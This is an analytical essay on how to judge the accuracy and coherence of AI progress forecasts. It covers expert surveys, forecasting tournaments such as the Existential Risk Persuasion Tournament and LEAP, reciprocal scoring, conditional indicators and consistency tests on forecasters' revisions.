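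The experts gave a 10% chance to six tasks that had been achieved, and those six account for 71% of the total error. Most of them involve language, speech or code, so the experts arguably made one large mistake, about language models, which the Brier score counted several times. Levermore thinks the result should make people trust the survey's other dates slightly more, but he warns that accuracy on near milestones may not carry over to distant ones. Even a slight increase in trust seems generous, given how well assigning the same probability to every task would have scored.

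### The later surveys

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 survey with its 2022 repeat. He used his own list of achievements to check the year by which the experts gave each task a 50% chance of being achieved. In the 2016 survey, six tasks came earlier than the experts' median and six came later, roughly the even split one would hope for. Only the Angry Birds task fell outside the experts' 90% interval.

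The 2022 survey put the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of whom hadn't taken part before. When Alexander checked it in 2023, nine tasks had come early and none had come late. Part of this apparent failure was inevitable, because the earliest median was 2024, so in 2023 a task could be early but could not yet be late. Counting early and late arrivals at that point has the same flaw as grading only the products that have failed. A proper score for the medians would have been just as uninformative, since it would have given every one of them the same score as a forecast of 2100.

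Alexander has stronger evidence than the count. The experts had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. With 32 tasks, a well-calibrated group should see about three such surprises at most. In several cases, the experts were forecasting milestones that AI had already reached. For example, AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 put that milestone in 2027. Alexander also credits ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, with five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. Because a single release accounts for all five, they are closer to one surprise than to five, as with the 2016 tasks.

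He suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years, whatever the date. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical predicted year moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and staying the same distance away. People who forecast like this will look accurate if the breakthrough happens to come at the end of the usual interval, and wrong if it comes sooner. One survey graded at one date can't distinguish such luck from skill.

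The next round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Its predicted dates were earlier than those from 2022 for most of the 32 shared tasks. The 2023 survey is too recent for its medians to be much of a test of accuracy, but the 2016 survey can now be tested much better than when Levermore graded it. At that time, only eight of its 32 median dates had passed, compared with 28 by the summer of 2026.

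## Does short-range accuracy show whose long-range forecasts to trust?

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2100 yet, so people often decide how much to trust it by grading the same forecaster's predictions about next year. For example, researchers now ask superforecasters about human extinction, although these forecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years.

Short-range accuracy helps identify whose long-range forecasts to trust only if it reflects skill more than luck, and if that skill carries over to long-range questions. Someone who does well on next year's questions because she follows the news closely may have no advantage on questions about 2100. People who disagree about the long range must also give different answers to the short-range questions. If two forecasters make the same predictions for 2025 and opposite ones for 2100, they will get the same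 short-range score, which can't help anyone choose between them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

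Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the questions could be used to separate good forecasters from poor ones, but the two groups in the tournament scored too closely to rank.

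Individual participants failed to beat the no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Anyone looking for guidance in 2022 would probably have done better using the median than picking an expert.

The groups did differ on AI in the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred. The MATH benchmark contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

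| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts' better result on AI could therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology, though the AI experts and the climate experts were probably different people.

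*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in forecasting AI benchmark results, organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. Forecasters underestimated progress in his 2021 contest and again in a follow-up about 2023. In the follow-up the order was reversed, and experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Expert or superforecaster status is therefore a poor guide to who will be right about AI, even at short range.

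### Accurate forecasters were no more or less worried

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range risk estimates are most credible.

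This result shows only that the more accurate participants didn't lean noticeably towards high or low estimates of risk. It doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because testing that would require knowing what happens by 2100.

Even a real tendency could be hard to see. With 169 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation near zero extends about 0.15 in each direction. Noise in either measurement also shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

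$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{accuracy}} \times R_{\text{risk}}}$$

Each $R$ is the reliability of a measurement, the share of its variation that isn't noise. If that share is 40% for the accuracy scores and 60% for the risk estimates, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which could easily go undetected in the tournament.

The risk estimates may be very noisy. In a related survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought this affected the tournament's participants less, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal.

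A better explanation for the missing correlation is that people who disagreed about the far future often agreed about the near future. Among the long-run questions, participants disagreed most about extinction from AI. Yet the institute found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both groups make similar short-range forecasts, scoring them can't show which group is right about 2100, however many of the forecasts resolve.

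The results also might not hold for experts in general, because the experts who stayed may have been unusually diligent and unusually open to arguments about extinction. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and around 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to check whether people who were accurate on questions resolving by 2024 are also accurate on these, which would directly test whether skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to eight. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

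### Why many AI questions can be only a few tests

The four AI results in the table look like strong evidence for the experts. The experts gave the MATH outcome 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did. The factors for the other three outcomes are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, and multiplying all four gives about 65. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to have the better model of AI would now be 98% sure that the experts had it.

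But multiplying assumes the four results are independent. Like most of the surprises in the 2016 survey, they largely reflect one trend, the improvement of language models.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average. If every pair of results has the same correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

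A rough way to discount the factor of 65 is to raise it to the power $n_{\text{eff}}/n$:

| Correlation between results | Effective number of tests | Factor in favour of the experts | Resulting confidence in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 65 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 74% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between these questions, but it's probably well above zero for tests that all depend on the same models. Adding more benchmarks helps very little. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions give about as much information as three independent ones, and an unlimited number would give only as much as 3.3.

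Repeating the test elsewhere doesn't fully solve the problem either. Steinhardt's contests also covered MATH and MMLU, so they partly retest the same trend. A grader would learn more from questions about outcomes with different causes, such as how fast companies adopt AI, how many data centres get built and what governments do.

### The near-term record of LEAP

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), covers some of those subjects. It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For example, the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

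In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating the progress" of the best systems.

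The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The institute also notes that the problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, although the best score would still count.

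Another survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about the longest software task an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May the research organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of the year remained. The experts' median would be too low if the record rose by more than another 18 minutes.

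Both cases suggest that the panel expects too little progress. But grading before the deadline can reveal only forecasts that expected too little progress, as with the early check on the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Both questions are also about software, so they are not two independent tests.

The AI Digest survey did better at about the same lead time. Its median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI found one large miss among the benchmarks, on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So people can forecast AI benchmarks a year ahead reasonably well, and their larger errors tend to be underestimates.

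The institute hopes to identify the LEAP forecasters who were most accurate on questions like these and see what they believe about other topics. It would have to make the same assumption as in the 2022 tournament, and it would be judging accuracy on benchmark questions that mostly follow one trend.

### Grading people on how well they predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is one way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Scores are available at once, even for a question about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hope that, if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, they will converge on the most accurate answer as the natural choice.

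Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can converge on more than one answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. If the others know that at least one forecaster always does the careful modelling, and expect it to lead to one answer, only 500 million remains stable. This is why reciprocal scoring relies on people with strong records.

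Their more general model shows when honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes the true value is $\theta$ and expects the others to say $m$. She cares about being right with weight $a$ and about the prize with weight $b$, and both penalties grow with the square of the distance. Her best report is

$$f = \frac{a\,\theta + b\,m}{a + b}$$

In the model, everyone receives independent and unbiased information, so a forecaster expects the others to agree with her on average. Then $m$ equals $\theta$, and she reports what she believes. But an expert might believe the risk of extinction is 6% and expect a team of superforecasters to say 1%. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, her best report is 2%, so reciprocal scoring rewards her for giving a forecast she thinks is wrong.

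Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who on 4 and 5 June 2021 forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices for 30 June. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no reward for accuracy. The groups' median errors for best guesses were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a standardised scale where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses, but it did slightly worse for full distributions (−0.51 against −0.61, a statistically significant difference).

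This is good evidence that the method motivates people to work, but all the questions resolved within four weeks. Over such a short period, well-informed people mostly share the same good information, and a forecaster who expects them to be accurate is usually right. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that people who are good at predicting other forecasters also tend to be accurate at short range, but it says it's unclear whether this holds at long range.

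In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change that number. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Some of their judgments, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, agreed with later research. Three-week stay-at-home orders ranked as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

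The forecasters predicted far too few deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a forecaster for sharing this error. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

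The method also discourages people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams work for an obscure article but not for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which may be impossible for anyone on the other team to find. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers have to keep team membership anonymous.

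In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range judgment. It may be, but people whose own views are close to the median may also find the median easier to guess.

Predictions about what other panelists will say can easily be mistaken for predictions about the world. One LEAP question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of several AI scenarios in December 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* explained that someone who thinks 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, whether they are 99% or only 51% sure of that figure.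 The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP's question about AGI, for which the median expert's date is 2050, also depends on what most panelists will say.

### Asking which near events would change the far forecast

Another substitute is the conditional indicator, a near-term event that would change what someone believes about the far future. A forecaster gives the probability of the event, then makes two long-range forecasts, one assuming it happens and one assuming it doesn't.

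Suppose she gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance. Here are two possible indicators, with invented numbers:

| | Routine milestone | Rare milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens by 2028 | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 11% | 46% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 9% | 6% |
| Expected change in the far forecast | 1 point | 7.2 points |

If the near event has probability $e$ and the two far forecasts differ by $d$, the expected change in her far forecast is $2e(1-e)d$. The routine milestone is harder to predict, but its outcome would barely change that forecast. The rare one probably won't happen, yet learning whether it does would change her forecast much more on average. A tournament that chooses questions because they are uncertain and easy to resolve could end up with mostly routine milestones.

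METR and the institute tried something similar for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for forecasts of faster progress and its effects on society, conditional on hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. They partly wanted to find where the experts disagreed most about what such results would mean. Two people may give a milestone the same probability but disagree about what reaching it would imply, and scoring only their milestone forecasts wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

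But only the probability given to the near event can be graded soon, because the 46% and the 6% are still forecasts about 2100. If a grader rewards forecasters for naming indicators that would change their minds a lot, they can claim larger changes than they expect. Rewarding them for later revising by the amount they promised encourages them to stick to the promise even after learning that it was a mistake.

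*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes having forecasters predict how informative other skilled forecasters will find each question. This makes exaggeration harder, but it can reward fashionable indicators for the same reason that reciprocal scoring can reward fashionable forecasts.

Another problem is that a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. Tetlock (2026) and several co-authors asked economists, AI company employees and three other groups to forecast the US economy in a scenario of rapid AI progress. Participants who think that scenario unlikely have little reason to work hard on those forecasts.

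An indicator can also be informative without causing the outcome it predicts. Karger and colleagues give the example of a government that requires masks when deaths are already rising. A forecaster may then correctly expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even if she believes that masks save lives. A minister who took the difference between her forecasts with and without a mandate to be the effect of the policy would cancel it. Similarly, an AI company's decision to pause training might be associated with a higher risk of catastrophe because companies pause when they have found something dangerous.

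LEAP gives some evidence of how much people revise in practice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. It is hard to judge after the fact whether those were the right reactions to nine months of AI news. If panelists stated beforehand how particular results would change their ratings, a grader could at least check whether the ratings later changed that way.

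## When do one forecaster's near and far forecasts contradict each other?

Someone who gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 has made a mistake, because every arrival by 2027 is also an arrival by 2030. We can find the mistake without waiting until 2030 because we are comparing the forecasts with each other instead of with the outcome. The same kind of check also works on forecasts about 2100.

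### Nested deadlines

Correcting this mistake improves the forecaster's score whatever happens. Suppose she replaces both numbers with 50%. These are her total Brier scores on the two questions:

| Outcome | 60% by 2027, 40% by 2030 | 50% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives by the end of 2027 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Arrives from 2028 to 2030 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Has not arrived by the end of 2030 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

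The guaranteed gain is only 0.01 per question, even though her forecasts were 20 percentage points apart in the wrong direction. If they had been 10 points apart, the gain would have been a quarter as large.

The same rule applies when reaching one milestone means having reached another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi quotes forecasts the AI Futures Project made in late 2026. Its forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. AI research is white-collar work, so anyone who gives the second milestone 65% has to give the first at least 65% by the same date.

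Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and about "general AI", which is harder to achieve. In June 2026, Metaculus listed these dates:

| Chance of arrival | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 November 2026 | 20 March 2029 |
| 50% | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 75% | March 2032 | June 2041 |

The easier milestone comes first in every row, so the community passes this check.

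Other medians may only appear to contradict each other. In October 2025, the median on the Metaculus question about the easier milestone, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 17 October 2027. On a related question, the median time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI was 32.8 months. Adding the two gives July 2030, almost three years before the median of June 2033 for general AI. A superintelligent AI would presumably be general, so the order seems impossible.

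But the medians of two delays don't always add up to the median of their total. Suppose each of two independent delays is equally likely to last one, two or 12 years. Their medians add up to four years, but the median of their total is 13 years. Also, only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

### Converting a conditional median

In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date for it was 2050. It is tempting to read this as a 50% chance by 2050, but the second number covers only the cases in which agreement comes before 2100. The overall chance is

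$$P(\text{by 2050}) = P(\text{by 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050} \mid \text{by 2100}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The experts' other dates, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, convert in the same way. The conditional chance of 25% by 2039 becomes an overall chance of 20%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the published points.

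Even the 40% is approximate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately. Here are two imaginary panels of three people, who give the same six answers in different combinations:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Panel 2 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| | 80% | 90% | 72% |
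| | 60% | 50% | 30% |

In both panels the median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median person's chance by 2050 is 47.5% in the first panel and 30% in the second. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median.

Conditional forecasts also have to fit the overall forecast. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance can't consistently give it 20% if companies pause training and 15% if they don't, because the overall chance has to lie between those two numbers.

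### A slowdown between two medians

Two forecasts can be logically compatible and still need an explanation. In the same LEAP survey, panelists forecast the record for the longest software task an AI can complete 80% of the time, which then stood at 1.5 hours. Besides forecasting the record for the end of 2026, they named the year in which it would reach eight hours. From these answers we can work out how quickly each group expected the record to double:

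| | Median for end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Doubling time in 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

(The last column assumes that the record reaches eight hours in the middle of the stated year.)

The experts' median forecasts are consistent only if progress slows to about a fifth of its 2026 speed, and the public's only if it slows to less than a tenth. Progress might slow that much, and the medians on the two questions may come from different people. But an expert who gave both answers should be able to say what will cause the slowdown. If she can't, she may have followed the recent trend for the near question and picked a comfortable-sounding year for the far one.

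### How much should a forecast move?

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance today but expects to give it 40% next month. She should say 40% now, because she already knows whatever makes her expect the rise. A coherent probability will change as news arrives, but its expected change is always zero, a property that makes it a martingale.

Small moves in one direction can still be much more common than moves in the other. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he has a 50% chance of making one on each of the last three days, his chance of winning starts at 12.5% and doubles with each day he avoids one, to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. An observer who sees him win will have seen only rises, but each day his chance of winning was equally likely to fall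 to zero. Forecasts that an AI milestone will arrive by some deadline usually show the opposite pattern, falling a little in most months and jumping if the milestone arrives.

Augenblick and Rabin use this property to test whether someone revises too much or too little. They define movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty as $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the current forecast. If the next forecast is $\pi'$, then

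$$E\big[(\pi'-\pi)^2\big] = E[\pi'^2] - \pi^2 = \pi(1-\pi) - E\big[\pi'(1-\pi')\big]$$

Both steps use the fact that $\pi'$ equals $\pi$ on average. The right-hand side is the expected fall in uncertainty, which always equals the expected movement. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the whole life of a question equals the uncertainty at the start.

A forecast goes from 30% to 60%, then to 50%, and then to 100% when the event happens. Its movement is $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.35$, and its initial uncertainty was $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so it moved two thirds more than expected.

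That proves nothing about the forecaster. Someone who correctly says 30% and hears no news until the outcome will have a movement of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The expected movement is 0.21, as it should be, but 30% of the time this forecaster will move more than the one in the example. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a single series that starts at 30% would need a movement of about 2.5 for us to reject coherence with 95% confidence.

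A single series of forecasts cannot show that a forecaster moved too little. If she goes from 30% to zero in 36 equal monthly steps, her movement is only 0.0025, but she may have been right each month that the event's arrival would have sent her forecast to 100%.

The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about 15 questions with forecasts that start at 30%. A test on AI questions would need more, because one model release can move many of the forecasts at once.

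They tried the test on more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. On Betfair, a betting exchange, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal for sports events after they filtered out very rapid price changes.

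Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget older evidence, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first opinion. The same person may do both. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they will revise their forecasts too much after each new benchmark score and too little after a breakthrough.

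A recent dispute shows how hard this is to judge from published dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Zvi agreed with the direction but told forecasters making such changes, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." If that is right, the revision was predictable, and a coherent forecaster would have made it earlier. But Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred, and a surprise that large justifies a large revision.

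The movement test can't settle this for dates because it needs probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revisions to an expected value can be likely for a coherent forecaster if the possible values are spread widely enough. Publishing the chance of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, with each median would let others check a forecaster's revisions.

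### Regnier's tests on hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters routinely publish many forecasts of one event. As Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the US National Hurricane Center gave daily probabilities that New York City would have winds above 34 knots on 29 October. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) lists them as 14%, 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds did occur. All the revisions were upward, which would be suspicious if it happened storm after storm but means little for one storm.

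Regnier proposes two checks that don't require knowing the outcome. Revisions should average zero, and one revision shouldn't help to predict the next. If an upward revision is usually followed by another, the forecaster is responding to news too slowly. A smooth series of forecasts is therefore a warning sign, since coherent forecasts tend to look jagged. These checks are useful for hurricanes because the actual wind speed may be unknown if no working instrument was in the right place.

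In *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, Regnier (2018) later applied methods of this kind to the center's wind forecasts and to statistical election forecasts, and found evidence that both could be improved with the predictors they already used.

An example in the 2014 paper shows how an ordinary score can miss such faults. Two forecasting systems each give a probability of 60% or 40% at first, and 80% or 20% later. Both are perfectly calibrated at each stage and have the same Brier scores, 0.240 and then 0.160. When the first forecast is 60%, the later forecasts average 60% in the sound system but 44% in the faulty one. Someone who knew this pattern could combine the faulty system's two forecasts and improve the later score from 0.160 to 0.149.

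All these tests require the event to stay the same. The deadline for "AGI within ten years" moves every year, so a forecaster who gave it 20% in 2022 and 50% in 2026 was forecasting AGI by 2032 the first time and by 2036 the second. The tests apply to her revisions only if she also gave probabilities for a fixed year.

### Why a median date can keep slipping

Each month that passes without the milestone is evidence that it won't come early, so a coherent forecaster's median date should often move later. A median that keeps moving later is not, by itself, a sign that she is making excuses.

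Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median arrival date is then 3.1 years away. If a year passes without the milestone, the yearly chance is still 20% and her median is still 3.1 years away, so the median date has moved one year later.

More generally, let $S(t)$ be the probability, under her original forecast, that the milestone has not arrived by time $t$. If it hasn't, her new median $m$ satisfies $S(m) = S(t)/2$. Let $h$ be the hazard, i.e. the chance of arrival per day given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet. Differentiating gives

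$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{h(t)}{h(m)}$$

Each day that passes without the event moves a forecaster's median date later by more than a day if she thinks the daily chance is higher now than it will be around that date, and by less than a day if she expects the chance to rise by then.

The community median for weakly general AI has slipped steadily. The December 2024 and July 2025 values come from stored copies of the question on Metaculus and the last one from its list of AGI questions:

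| Date of copy | Median | Slip since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 142 days |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 168 days in 104 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 250 days in 233 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 61 days in 36 |

From July 2025 to July 2026, the Metaculus community's median moved 479 days later in 373 days, or about 1.3 days per day. If the community had forecast a constant daily chance, the passing of time alone would have moved the median one day per day. But in July 2025 it gave 25% by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. The daily chance was therefore much higher at the start, so the passing of time alone could move the median by more than one day per day.

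Interpolating between those dates puts about 37% of the probability before 26 July 2026. If the community had learned only that there was no arrival by then, it should have moved its median to about May 2029. Its actual median was about nine months earlier, so it wasn't pushing its forecast back too fast. Either the year's AI news pulled the median earlier, or forecasters didn't adjust enough for the lack of an arrival. New participants may also have changed the median.

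A forecaster's median date can slip steadily even if her forecasts are coherent, but they may still be bad forecasts. Suppose she gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. Until it arrives, her median will always be almost seven years away. Her initial forecast implies a 35% chance that the milestone won't arrive within ten years and a 4% chance that it won't arrive within 30. If it hasn't arrived after 30 years, her revisions will still pass every check in this section, but we will have good reason to think her 10% estimate was too high from the start.

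A median that moves earlier needs more explanation, since time without an arrival pushes it later. The median moved earlier in each new AI Impacts survey, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five groups of experts it reviews shortened their estimates in recent years. So many revisions in one direction could mean that people are slow to update on news, but all the groups were watching the same language models. Some experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* prefer to count the repeated underestimates of AI progress as one large correlated error, which they expect to fade. Others think something about AI makes the usual forecasting methods fail.

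### Different wording, different dates

Survey answers can also contradict each other because of how the questions are worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, machines had a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of outdoing them at every occupation until 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

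Each respondent answered only one of these questions, so no individual gave both dates. But because the organisers assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had similar beliefs. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that many researchers didn't have a settled view that they could report consistently.

The surveys also asked some respondents for the year with a 50% chance of arrival and others for the chance of arrival within a given number of years. Both answers describe the same curve of probability over time, but asking for a probability tended to produce later dates. A grader who takes a near forecast from one kind of question and a far forecast from the other could therefore find a contradiction caused by the difference in questions. Using the same kind of question at every lead time avoids this problem.

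Definitions can differ even within one publication. LEAP's question required an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article on the survey describes an AI that beats top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, and it mentions no limit on cost. Comparing the 2050 median with another forecast would require knowing which definition the panelists had in mind.

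### Does inconsistency predict inaccuracy?

Contradictory forecasts can always be improved, as the example with 60% and 40% showed, but they can still score better than consistent ones. If that milestone arrives in 2027, the contradictory forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.26, while a consistent forecaster who said 5% for both deadlines gets a worse score of 0.90. Regnier similarly notes that a decision maker could gain more from a system that fails these tests than from one that passes them.

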